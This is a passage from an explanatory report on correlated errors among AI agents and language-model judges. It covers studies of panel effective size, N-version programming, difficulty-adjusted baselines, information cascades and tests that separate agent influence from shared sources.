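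Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each picked a model at random to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had ranked applicants at random. This comparison overstates the harm from shared errors because 20 perfectly accurate firms would also reject many of the same unsuitable applicants.

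### A panel of nine judges

Kohli measured how useful a panel of nine language-model judges is. The models came from seven developers and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On two datasets, the judges decided whether one statement followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. On the third, they chose the better of two explanations for a pair of observations. Kohli used 1,000 questions from each dataset. A hundred people had answered each question, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct.

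| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number of the nine judges | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
| Majority of the panel right | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Best single judge right | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |
| Predicted for independent judges | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% |

On the first dataset, MNLI, the average φ was 0.39, and the bootstrap interval for the effective number ran from 2.07 to 2.31. The eigenvalue method gave 2.16, so the panel had no grouping strong enough to make the two methods disagree. The estimate stabilized after 200 to 300 questions and barely depended on the last few judges, since panels of five already averaged 1.96. At the same average correlation, the effective number would stay below 2.6 for a panel of any size.

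The comparison somewhat favors the best single judge, because Kohli could identify it only after seeing the correct answers. A company choosing one judge in advance might pick a worse one. Still, six of the nine judges lowered the panel's accuracy on MNLI. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors closely resembled those of Claude and GPT-4o, raised accuracy by 1.3 points.

The nine judges were unanimous on 319 MNLI questions and wrong on 29 of them (9.1%). Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02% of their unanimous verdicts. Unanimity was still informative, since the majority was right only 63% of the time when any judge dissented.

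Kohli then tried to make the judges less alike by changing how they worked:

| Change on the MNLI questions | Effective number | Majority right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.18 | 72.0% |
| Different wording of the instructions | 2.17 | 72.5% |
| Answer labels in reverse order | 2.15 | 72.9% |
| More randomness in the answers | 2.17 | 71.8% |
| Step-by-step reasoning before answering | 1.94 | 69.2% |

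Step-by-step reasoning made the errors more alike and the panel less accurate. The panel's effective number was also low, at 1.99, when the judges had to choose the better of two chatbot responses, even though the panel was right 92.7% of the time.

Kohli made each change to all nine judges at once, so the table doesn't show whether giving each judge different instructions would help. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, came closer to testing that by reordering the options for only one judge at a time. In 37 of 91 cases, the panel's departures from the human answers became more alike instead of less.

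Choosing judges from different developers helped little. Judges from the same family had an average φ of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for judges from different families, and the three most similar pairs were all of judges from different families. A panel of the best judge from each of the seven families had an effective number of 1.93. Seven judges chosen without regard to family averaged 2.09, so the more varied panel was slightly less independent. Kohli attributes this to the best judges tending to fail on the same hard questions.

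More complex ways of combining the votes didn't recover most of the missing accuracy. Dawid and Skene's method, described earlier, scored 70.7% on MNLI, which was lower than a simple majority vote. Giving more weight to more accurate judges scored 72.2%, even though Kohli used the correct answers to set the weights. Across all four sets of questions, these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. Weights based on the correlations between judges closed 21% of the gap on the chatbot responses but made the panel 2.5 points less accurate on AlphaNLI.

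For comparison, Kohli estimated that ten people would be worth 5.8, 4.8 and 4.0 independent votes on the three datasets. Kohli simulated the panel by randomly drawing ten of the hundred recorded answers to each question, which treats annotators as interchangeable. This may be reasonable for strangers recruited online, but ten colleagues with the same training might be much less independent.

The answer key also favours people in this comparison, because it can reveal errors the models share but hides many that people share. If most annotators misread a question in the same way, their mistake becomes the correct answer, and any model that reads the question properly is marked wrong. This problem should be smallest on the 179 MNLI questions where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, and the nine models were still worth only 2.67 votes there. So the low figure for the models is better supported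 than the claim that people are twice as independent.

### Larger and newer panels

Li and colleagues repeated the measurement on the same three datasets with 32 models from ten developers, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. By Kohli's formula, the panel provided 1.97, 2.23 and 2.00 effective votes, slightly fewer than the original nine judges, even though it had more than three times as many models and most of them were newer. On a fourth dataset, a different panel of 32 judged whether online comments were toxic and provided 1.68 effective votes.

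The effective number also depends on the formula used to calculate it. The *participation ratio*, which uses all the eigenvalues instead of only the largest, gives 3.5, 4.4 and 3.8 on the same errors of the same 32 models. These numbers are higher because the formula averages the squares of the correlations, and squaring makes the correlations smaller (0.4 becomes 0.16). Effective numbers from two studies are comparable only if both used the same formula.

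Li and colleagues measured how well the panel's split of votes matched the split among a hundred people, rather than whether the judges matched the most common human answer. On that test, the 32 models did as well as 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 people drawn at random. A company that wants to predict how divided its customers will be needs this figure, while one that wants a single correct verdict needs the figure based on errors.

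A commercial project produced a similar estimate. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and instructions to check product labels for online shops and estimated that they were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Unlike Kohli's panel, this one outperformed each of its members. A panel with a low effective number of votes can therefore still be useful, even though most of its members add little.

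Several of these studies compared pairs of models from the same family with pairs from different families:

| Panel | Error correlation, same family | Error correlation, different families |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli, 9 judges | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| *SynthAVE*, 21 judges | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Chen, 15 models, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, 15 models, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, 15 open models | 0.36 | 0.26 |

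In every row, the correlation is lower between families than within them, but it is never close to zero. The difference is largest for *SynthAVE*, where some judges from the same family differed only in their instructions.

A lower correlation doesn't always mean fewer shared mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues took their verdicts from *probes*, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its written answer. With one type of probe, both models accepted the same false claim 9.8% of the time for pairs within a family and 8.9% across families. With another type, the figures were 8.4% and 8.9%, so the more varied pairs did slightly worse. Rearranging the formula for φ shows why:

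share both wrong = *ab* + φ × √(*a*(1 − *a*) × *b*(1 − *b*)).

The first term depends only on how often each agent is wrong. Suppose agent B is wrong 30% of the time and has a φ of 0.43 with agent A. If the company replaces B with an agent that is wrong 40% of the time and has a φ of 0.3 with A, the number of shared mistakes per 1,000 questions rises from 180 to 187, even though the two agents' mistakes are less correlated. A company choosing a second agent to check the first should compare the rate of shared mistakes as well as the correlation.

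The highest correlations come from forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model estimated the probabilities of 568 future events, and the correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. At the average of 0.77, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Removing questions whose answers might have been in the training data hardly changed the average. The paper contrasts this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but those figures come from earlier research on other questions. When an event that seemed unlikely happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction, so a set of questions with many surprises produces high correlations among people too. A fair comparison would need people and models to forecast the same events.

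## Separating shared mistakes from hard questions

Two agents' errors can correlate even if the agents work separately and have nothing in common. One cause is *shared difficulty*, which means that agents tend to fail on the same questions because those questions are hard for all of them.

Suppose two agents, built by different companies and trained on different data, each assess the same 1,000 suppliers. Half of the suppliers publish detailed accounts, and the other half publish almost nothing. Within each half, one agent's mistake about a supplier doesn't make the other agent any more likely to be wrong about it.

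| Suppliers | Each agent wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 500 with detailed accounts | 10% | 1% |
| 500 with almost none | 50% | 25% |
| All 1,000 | 30% | 13% |

Each agent is wrong 30% of the time overall, so a manager who saw only the totals would expect both to be wrong about 9% of suppliers. They are both wrong about 13%, which gives φ = (0.13 − 0.09)/0.21 ≈ 0.19. If one agent is wrong about a supplier, that supplier probably publishes very little, so the chance that the other is wrong too rises from 30% to 43%.

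Larger differences in difficulty produce larger correlations. If the agents never erred on the easy half and erred 60% of the time on the hard half, they would both be wrong about 18% of suppliers, and φ would be 0.43. The pair of agents used earlier to explain φ had these same figures. Their shared mistakes could have come from a common source or just from the mixture of easy and hard suppliers.

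Any claim that agents agree too much depends on a *baseline of independence*, which is how much the agents would be expected to agree if they made their mistakes independently. The baseline for φ is calculated as if every question were equally hard.

### Programs written by separate teams

Software engineers faced this problem in the 1980s. In *N-version programming*, several teams write a program to the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority's output. If the versions fail independently, a majority should almost never fail at once.

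Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why that is too optimistic. Imagine all the programs that programmers might write to one specification, and let θ be the share of them that fail on a given input. Two programs picked at random both fail on that input with probability θ². Averaged over all inputs,

probability that both fail = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

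The first term is the rate expected under independence. The second, the variance of θ, is zero if every input is equally hard and positive otherwise. In the supplier example, θ is 0.1 or 0.5, so its variance is 0.04, which is the difference between 9% and 13%. The formula gives the average over all possible pairs. A particular pair can do better, for instance if the two programs fail on different inputs.

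The effect is easy to miss when failures are rare. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's illustrations, 98.98% of inputs cause no program to fail, and each of the rest causes between 1% and 10% of programs to fail. An average program fails on about 2 inputs in 10,000. The correlation between two programs' failures is only 0.03, yet they fail together about 145 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. Bringing the majority's failure rate below one in a billion would take 17 programs, instead of the 5 needed if failures were independent. On an input that causes more than half of all programs to fail, adding programs makes the majority more likely to fail. Eckhardt and Lee invented the distributions in their illustrations because nobody had measured a real one.

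In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson compared 27 programs written by students at two universities. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. Each program had to decide from simulated radar readings whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. After each program had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million more. They counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 results on a test differed from a carefully checked reference program's.

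Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the tests. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 127 expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed together.

Most of the mistakes the programs shared were subtle. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the programs used. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. The shared mistakes that Knight and Leveson had analysed all occurred in programs from both universities, so a single lecturer or classroom is unlikely to explain them.

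Knight and Leveson's baseline gave each program the same chance of failing on every test. Eckhardt and Lee's model therefore predicts the excess if some tests are harder than others. Knight and Leveson considered this explanation plausible, and the students had named similar parts of the problem as the hardest. Knight and Leveson also suggested that the excess may arise because testing catches one programmer's unusual mistakes more easily than it catches common misconceptions, so the misconceptions remain.

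Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with programs written by AI. They combined five coding tools with 23 language models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the first 200 tests. Two or more of the 48 failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with 115 expected if they had failed independently. Most of the faulty programs made the same mistake when checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. They calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest circle containing them and can be enormous if the points lie almost in a line.

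Voting still helped. The programs failed 387 tests on average, while majority votes among three programs failed an average of 131. More than half of that 387 comes from one program that failed 10,469 tests. Any two better programs can outvote it, but voting can't correct the mistake about circles if two of the three programs make it.

The models may have made that mistake because the geometry is hard for anyone, or because they learned the same faulty shortcut from the same published code. We can't tell which by counting joint failures.

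### Adding difficulty to the baseline

Many studies of language models also use a baseline that treats all questions as equally hard, including those of Kim and colleagues and of Goel and colleagues, described earlier. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the leaderboard data that Kim and colleagues had used, to see how much excess agreement would remain if the baseline accounted for difficulty. Nikhil Garg is an author of both this paper and the one by Kim and colleagues.

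They used *item response theory*, which researchers developed for educational tests. It estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question from the same set of answers. In the version Jo and colleagues used, the probability that a model answers a question correctly is

P(correct) = Φ(*a*θ + *d*).

Here θ is the model's ability (not Eckhardt and Lee's θ), *d* is higher for easier questions, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns any number into a probability, so 0 becomes 50% and 1.28 becomes 90%. A model with an ability of 0 therefore has a 90% chance of answering a question with *d* = 1.28 correctly and a 50% chance with *d* = 0, like the agents facing the two kinds of supplier. If *a* is 1, a model with an ability of 1 has chances of 99% and 84% on those questions.

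The theory assumes that, given these numbers, models succeed or fail independently, so it can serve as a baseline. Jo and colleagues scored each answer 1 if right and 0 if wrong, then subtracted the theory's probability of a right answer. They measured how strongly these differences, or *residuals*, correlated between models. For the two supplier agents, subtracting 70% from every score leaves a correlation of 0.19. Subtracting 90% for the easy suppliers and 50% for the hard ones leaves no correlation.

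The leaderboard data showed a similar pattern. Among the 72 models in the Stanford data, adjusting for question difficulty greatly reduced the correlations and turned some from strongly positive to slightly negative. The correlations also shrank among the 451 models in the Hugging Face data. On this evidence alone, much of the earlier excess agreement could be due to some questions being harder than others.

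### Why a uniform group can look independent

Item response theory treats a question as hard if many of the models got it wrong. It uses no outside information about difficulty, so the models under investigation also determine the baseline.

Suppose ten identical copies of an agent answer 1,000 questions. On each question, either all ten are right or all ten are wrong. The best-fitting baseline makes every question trivially easy or impossibly hard, and its predictions match every answer. That leaves no prediction errors to correlate, so the copies appear to have no excess agreement.

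Jo and colleagues found the same effect in real data. When they analysed only the OpenAI models in the Stanford data, the remaining correlations were little more than noise, and many questions appeared extremely easy or hard. As they added models from other companies, the OpenAI models began to look correlated with one another. The added models disagreed with them on some questions, so those questions could no longer count as easy or hard for everyone.

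Jo and colleagues repeated the test with 57 programs that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Forty were random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. The forests looked unrelated when analysed as a group on their own, but correlations among them appeared once the researchers added other kinds of program and 25 artificial ones for which every question was equally hard.

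The low correlations in the Stanford data may therefore mean that the models err independently once difficulty is taken into account, or that the models are too similar for the method to detect what they share. Jo and colleagues could not determine which.

A baseline can also be so flexible that it explains away any correlation. Jo and colleagues prove that, for every possible pattern of right and wrong answers, some hidden factor makes the agents independent. One such factor is a label on each question listing the agents that answer it correctly. With five agents, there are at most 32 different labels. Once the label is known, every agent's result is certain, so one result provides no further information about another. The label screens off the results from one another, as Reichenbach required of a common cause, but it doesn't cause them. In the leaderboard data, the correlations shrank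 towards zero as Jo and colleagues allowed each model more separate abilities, up to 64.

The answers therefore can't determine the right baseline. Jo and colleagues recommend using knowledge of the agents to choose one, and deciding in advance which kinds of agreement to treat as expected. An analyst should use varied models and questions, try several reasonable baselines, and look for an explanation if the results differ.

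They followed this advice by giving each model two abilities instead of one. In the Stanford data, the two abilities rose and fell together and mostly reflected overall accuracy, which left the question open. In the Hugging Face data, the models formed two clusters, which roughly matched their developers and model families rather than their accuracy or their strength in particular subjects. Jo and colleagues concluded that some of the agreement in that data comes from the models' common origins. A baseline with two abilities would have hidden this by treating the effect of a common developer as a skill.

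### Measuring difficulty without the models

Difficulty can be measured on a group other than the agents being compared. *KCSAT-ML* (2026) measures the difficulty of mathematics questions by the share of students who got them wrong in a national exam. The length of the models' answers predicts the models' accuracy better than the students' error rate does. But the paper argues against basing difficulty on the models' disagreements, because that would make it impossible to test whether models fail on the same questions as people.

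Difficulty for people is an imperfect substitute for difficulty for language models, because a question may be easy for people but hard for any model, regardless of training. Adjusting for human difficulty therefore may not remove all the correlation that shared difficulty causes. Kohli measured difficulty by disagreement among human annotators and found that it explained only 6.8% of the nine judges' 22-point shortfall on MNLI.

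A correlation that remains after allowing for difficulty may also have a trivial cause. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, examined the answers of 24 models to 500 multiple-choice questions. The strongest pattern beyond overall ability came from preferences for particular answer letters. One small Llama model chose "A" in 81% of its replies, so it tended to score well on questions where A was correct. When Ali moved the options to different letters, the pattern followed the letters rather than the questions. Ali then counted a question as correct only if the model answered it correctly with the options in all four positions. This left only a marginal excess correlation, which disappeared when Ali kept just one model from each group of close relatives, such as Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B.

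### Thirty estimates with the same error

The choice of baseline matters most when many agents run on one model. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.51 million estimates from 15 small and medium-sized open models for *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*. The 529 questions were about quantities that people can usually only estimate, such as the number of piano tuners in a city. The researchers measured errors in powers of ten, so an answer ten times too high has an error of +1 and one ten times too low has an error of −1.

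They divided the error of each answer into three parts:

error = the model's overall bias + its usual further error on this question + the deviation of this one answer.

Averaging many answers from one model reduces only the last part. For the typical model, the middle part accounted for 90.6% of the variance in errors across questions. With that figure as ρ, the effective number of agents in a group of thirty is 30/(1 + 29 × 0.906), or about 1.1.

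Teams of thirty agents reduced the average single-agent error by a median of only 1.7%, and by 5.4% at most. If each model's answers had scattered evenly around the truth on every question, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%.

The agents in a team were nevertheless independent in one sense. After Fortuna and Bertalanič subtracted the model's average error on each question in each run, the correlation between teammates' remaining errors was between −0.01 and 0.03. Teams did about as well as random collections of the same model's answers to the same question. The correlation is therefore about 0 if the model's usual error on each question is subtracted first, and about 0.9 if it isn't. Thirty answers give a quite precise estimate of the model's typical answer, but little further evidence about whether that answer is right.

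Part of this error is common to different models. The errors in two answers to the same question correlated at 0.91 if both answers came from one model and 0.59 if they came from different models. All 15 models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, but this explained only about 17% of the typical model's question-level error. After Fortuna and Bertalanič removed that trend and limited the influence of extreme values, different models' average errors on each question still correlated at 0.60 to 0.69.

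Similar training text, misleading questions or wrong entries in the answer key could each produce that correlation. Fortuna and Bertalanič checked the key by looking for questions where the models agreed with one another but were far from the listed answer. They found 29 and could check four independently; the models were right on all four. Removing the 29 questions changed the models' average shared error by only about 5%, so a faulty key isn't the main cause.

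Discussion made agents agree much more but barely improved their accuracy. Agents in teams of five saw their teammates' answers and revised their own twice. The spread of answers within a team fell by 93%, but the typical model's error on individual questions barely changed. The team's error was 2.1% lower than a single agent's, at fifteen times the cost. In a second set of runs, agents that reviewed only their own answers improved at least as much, so the small gain probably came from revising rather than from discussion. A software fault had shown some agents incorrect versions of their teammates' numbers. The results were the same without the affected teams, but because of the fault, Fortuna and Bertalanič drew no conclusion about discussion between different models.

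Combining different models without discussion helped more. A team of five models of similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than the average of teams made up entirely of one of those models. However, none of 4,928 mixed teams was significantly better than a team made up entirely of the most accurate model. Across mixtures of five models, the members' average accuracy almost completely determined the team's error, and the correlation between their errors made little difference. The models differed so much in accuracy that including a weaker one usually raised the team's error more than its different mistakes lowered it.

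Other changes achieved little. Making the answers more random changed the error by about 1% at most. Giving each agent a different estimation method reduced the error by 4.6%, but with six such changes tested, that could be due to chance. Correcting the models' estimates using questions with known answers removed their overall bias but not their errors on individual questions.

Averaging is more useful when a model's answers vary widely. On 15 questions about the number of objects in a container, averaging thirty answers from one model reduced its error by 21.7%. All the models in the study had between 3 and 72 billion parameters (adjustable internal values) and ran with their extended reasoning modes off. Larger models that reason for longer may make smaller errors, and averaging may remove a different share of that error.

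### Trusting an agreement and choosing another agent

Shared errors, whatever their cause, matter to a manager deciding whether to trust a consensus. Suppose five agents like the two at the start of this section all say that a supplier will default. Naive aggregation gives a 98.6% probability that they are right, as before. The correct figure is 95.2%, because about one in ten unanimous verdicts concerns a supplier that publishes almost nothing, and half of those verdicts are wrong. An analyst who allowed for difficulty would correctly report that the agents have no excess correlation, but that would not justify multiplying the odds five times.

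The manager can do better by finding out how much the supplier publishes. Five matching verdicts give more than 99.99% confidence if it publishes detailed accounts, but leave the probability at its initial 50% if it publishes almost nothing.

The cause does matter when the company chooses another agent. Littlewood and Miller, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to programs that teams develop by different methods, and found that using different methods makes simultaneous failures less likely. What is hard for one method may be easy for another. Suppose the company already has one of the agents above and can add any of three candidates, each wrong 30% of the time overall:

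| Candidate's errors with detailed accounts | Candidate's errors with almost none | Both agents wrong | Share of the first agent's mistakes that the candidate repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 13% | 43% |
| 30% | 30% | 9% | 30% |
| 50% | 10% | 5% | 17% |

The third candidate might rely on bank payment data and have trouble with complicated accounts. It is no more accurate than the others, but it is the best at catching the first agent's mistakes. The company can measure the last column directly by giving each candidate the past suppliers that the first agent got wrong, without estimating how hard each supplier was.

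If candidates with different models, methods and sources all fail on the same suppliers, those suppliers are probably hard to judge from any information now available. The company would then gain more from getting new information about those suppliers than from adding another agent.

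## Finding out whether the agents influenced one another

Two agents may make the same mistake because they relied on the same source or because one of them followed the other. If they follow one another, each may have left evidence out of its report, and a manager can recover that evidence by getting their answers separately. Getting separate answers doesn't help if the agents share a source.

### How agents stop reporting their own evidence

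Suppose a series of agents assess the supplier one after another. Each has its own evidence, which points to the right answer 70% of the time and is conditionally independent of the others'. Each agent also sees the earlier verdicts, but not the evidence behind them. It gives whichever answer is more probable and tosses a coin if they are equally probable. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) uses this model to introduce three decades of research.

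The first agent reports what its evidence indicates, for example "default". If the second agent's evidence also indicates default, it agrees. If its evidence indicates the opposite, the two pieces cancel out and it tosses a coin, so it says "default" half the time. The second "default" is therefore 85% likely if the supplier will default and 65% likely if it won't. From even starting odds, the two matching verdicts give odds of 7/3 × 85/65 ≈ 3.05, or a probability of 75.3%.

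If the third agent's evidence points to no default, the odds are divided by 7/3, which leaves 1.31, or a 57% probability of default. Default is still more probable, so the third agent says "default" whatever its own evidence indicates. This is an *information cascade*, in which agents rationally make the same choice regardless of their own evidence. The fourth agent knows that the third would have said "default" in any case, so it learns nothing from the third verdict. It therefore also says "default" regardless of its own evidence, as does every later agent.

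| Verdicts, all "default" | Probability of default if independent | Probability of default if given in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 84.5% | 75.3% |
| 3 | 92.7% | 75.3% |
| 10 | 99.98% | 75.3% |

If the first two agents disagree, their evidence cancels out and the third decides as if it were first. The chance that a cascade has begun is 79% after two agents and 96% after four. The cascade is right 75.3% of the time, however long the series, while a majority of eleven independent agents would be right 92.2% of the time.

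The loss occurs because the later agents' evidence never enters the record, even though every agent in the series reasons correctly. If every agent published its evidence along with its verdict, the later ones would approach certainty. A smaller change would also help. If the second agent always reported what its own evidence indicated, two matching verdicts would have the full 84.5% chance of being right.

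The order in which the agents decide also matters. If the first is known to be even slightly more accurate than the rest, the second follows it, and the whole series reflects only the first agent's evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted from least to most senior, and that some courts, including the US Navy's, still do.

A cascade is also fragile because it rests on little evidence. One new piece of public evidence, no stronger than each agent's own, can bring the odds back down to 1.31. The next agent's own evidence then matters again, and a consensus of a hundred agents may reverse.

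### Evidence that returns by another route

Unlike agents in a cascade, many agents misinterpret the earlier verdicts. Engineers who work with sensor networks use the term *data incest* for information that an agent counts again because it comes back through others. *Removal of Data Incest in Multi-agent Social Learning in Social Networks* (Hamdi and Krishnamurthy, 2013) gives the example of a customer who rates a restaurant poorly online. A second customer, influenced by that rating, also rates the restaurant poorly. The first customer returns to the site, takes the second rating as confirmation, and posts another poor one.

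Agents 1 and 5 could do the same. Suppose agent 1 puts the probability of default at 70%, and agent 5 repeats this without any evidence of its own. If agent 1 then reads agent 5's report and treats it as independent, its confidence rises to 84.5%. After another round it reaches 92.7%, although neither agent has learned anything about the supplier.

A manager who knows what each agent saw can sometimes correct for evidence counted more than once. Suppose two agents each combine agent 1's verdict with equally good evidence of their own, and both report 84.5%. Multiplying their odds gives 96.7%, which counts agent 1's evidence twice. Dividing the combined odds by agent 1's odds of 7/3 gives the correct figure, 92.7%, but the manager needs agent 1's original report to do this. *Online Reputation and Polling Systems* (2015) describes a network in which one agent would count an early estimate three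 times. The agent can remove the extra copies exactly if it received that estimate directly, but not if it received only later estimates built on it.

When nobody allows for repeated information, well-connected agents gain more influence than their accuracy justifies. DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003), in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, call this failure *persuasion bias*. Suppose agent A hears from B and C, who each hear only from A, and all three repeatedly average their own estimate with those they hear. They converge on a figure in which A's first estimate has a weight of 3/7 and B's and C's have 2/7 each. If the three first estimates were equally accurate, each should have a weight of 1/3.

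### Whether people correct for repetition

In a laboratory experiment reported in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) paid participants to estimate the number of items in an imaginary container. Four computers each produced an independent and equally reliable estimate. One group saw all four estimates, while the other saw the first computer's estimate and three averages, each combining that estimate with one of the others. The second group could work out the other three estimates from the averages, so both groups should have given the same answers.

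| | Messages | Best estimate | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate estimates | 12, 9, 10, 0 | 7.75 | 8 |
| Overlapping estimates | 12, 10.5, 11, 6 | 7.75 | 9.1 |

Someone who averaged the overlapping messages without correcting for the overlap would answer 9.88. The two groups' answers differed significantly in nine out of ten tasks, in the direction of that mistake. Participants knew exactly how the computers produced the messages and had to pass a test on it before starting.

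Enke and Zimmermann scored each participant from 0, for full correction, to 1, for none. Most people scored near 0 or 1. The median was 0.68 with the standard payments. Tripling the payments made people spend longer on the tasks but barely changed the median, which was 0.65, according to the paper's appendix. When participants had only two computers and one average to untangle, the median was 0. It rose to 0.25 when the experimenters kept the two computers but added more messages, although the necessary arithmetic was the same.

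Most participants gave correct answers when they worked with both kinds of message, which drew attention to the difference. This suggests that people can do the calculation but often don't notice that they need to. A manager who reads five reports may therefore benefit more from seeing the original observations beside them than from a general warning.

*Belief Formation Under Signal Correlation* (Hossain and Okui, 2019) reports experiments in which participants gave too much weight to moderately or strongly correlated signals but too little to weakly correlated ones.

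### Why observation seldom settles the matter

If the logs don't show who read whose reports, a manager might try to infer influence from the agents' behaviour. In *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (1991), the economist Charles Manski showed how little such data can reveal and named the difficulty the *reflection problem*. Members of a group tend to behave alike, either because each responds to the group or because they all respond to something they share. The group's average behaviour is made up of its members' behaviour, so the two move together in either case.

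Suppose a company has many teams of agents. Each team reads its own credit report, which contains a risk score. An agent's estimate of the risk of default may depend on the score and on its teammates' average:

estimate = *γ* × score + *β* × team average.

Here *γ* is the effect of the report and *β* is the teammates' influence. Averaging over the team and solving for the average gives

team average = *γ* × score ÷ (1 − *β*).

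If estimates rise by 0.8 points for every point on the score, *γ* could be 0.8 and *β* zero, which would mean the agents ignore one another. But *γ* could also be 0.4 and *β* 0.5, and then one agent's mistake would spread to the rest. More data of the same kind would make the 0.8 figure more precise but would not show which explanation is correct.

Manski found that the two effects can be separated in some cases, such as when each agent has its own evidence that is related to its team's evidence but not determined by it. Even then, the analyst must already know which agents form a team, because this can't be inferred from the data on behaviour either.

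Knowing which agent acted first often isn't enough to tell whether it influenced the other. Shalizi and Thomas (2010) show why in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*. Suppose Ian jumps off a bridge after his friend Joey does. Joey's example may have inspired him. But they may have become friends through a love of roller coasters, and the taste for thrills behind it may have led both to jump. Joey's jump would then predict Ian's even if it had no effect on him. Similarly, an agent that chooses whose reports to read may choose colleagues that reason as it does, and it would often have agreed with them without reading their reports.

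Some researchers looked for influence in one-sided friendships, where one person names another as a friend but not the other way round. They argued that if the named friend's past behaviour predicts the other person's behaviour better than the reverse, the friend is probably influencing that person. Shalizi and Thomas simulated a network with no influence and found the same asymmetry. Researchers can identify influence if they measure the hidden trait well enough, or if they can intervene. For example, holding Joey back will tend to keep Ian off the bridge only if Joey influences Ian.

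Software for inferring causes from data has not solved the problem. *FoundCause* (Blöbaum, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) compares three programs that flag pairs of variables with a hidden common cause. It uses the F1 score, which is 1 if a program finds every such pair and raises no false alarms, and 0 if it finds none. On simulated data like those used to train the newest program, that program scored 0.30 and the other two scored 0.20 and 0.11. On 14 benchmark datasets from which the researchers had removed some variables, the scores were between 0.05 and 0.09. None of these data came from agents' reports, but a table of yes-or-no verdicts would usually give such programs even less information.

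### Tests that separate influence from a shared source

The simplest test is to collect *sealed first answers*, which each agent records before it sees any other agent's report. Agreement among these answers can't come from influence. If the agents then exchange reports and answer again, the change from first to final answers estimates the influence. Agents may also change their answers because they get a second attempt, so some of them should revise without seeing anyone else's work. In the experiment on estimation questions described earlier, agents that revised alone improved at least as much as agents that discussed.

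An agent's earlier output can also influence its later answers. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) found in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that errors at different steps of an agent's work were correlated, as one would expect when each step uses the results of earlier ones. A sealed answer should therefore come from a fresh session.

A second test is to cut one channel, such as a summary or a shared memory, and run the agents again with everything else unchanged. Repeating this for each channel shows which ones matter, which sealing the answers can't do because it blocks every channel at once. A third test is to change what one agent reads without changing the others' material.

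Suppose the manager in the supplier case doesn't trust the logs and wants to know how agents 1, 2 and 5 came to agree:

| Test | Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Agents 1 and 2 give sealed answers | Both still say "default" | They don't need contact to agree; the credit report may be the reason |
| | They now disagree | At least one had been following another agent |
| Agent 5 works without agent 1's summary | It stops predicting default | Its verdict depended on the summary |
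| | It still predicts default | It has some other basis, such as its training data or instructions |
| Only agent 1 gets an altered credit report, with no warning signs | Agents 1 and 5 change, agent 2 doesn't | Agent 1 relies on the report and influences agent 5 but not agent 2 |
| | All three change | Agent 1 influences agent 2 as well |
| | Only agent 1 changes | Neither of the others follows agent 1 |
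| | None changes | Agent 1's verdict doesn't depend on what the manager altered |

Giving the altered report to both agents 1 and 2 would be less useful, because all three agents would probably change their answers and the manager couldn't tell whether agent 2 had read the report or followed agent 1. To confirm that the report is a common cause of agent 1's and agent 2's answers, the manager can alter one agent's copy at a time. If each agent changes its answer only when its own copy changes, both rely on the report and neither follows the other.

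The manager can also find out how agent 5 uses the summary by reversing its verdict and leaving the figures unchanged. If agent 5 adopts the reversed verdict, it is copying. If it objects that the figures support the opposite verdict, it is checking the reasoning, and its agreement is stronger evidence.

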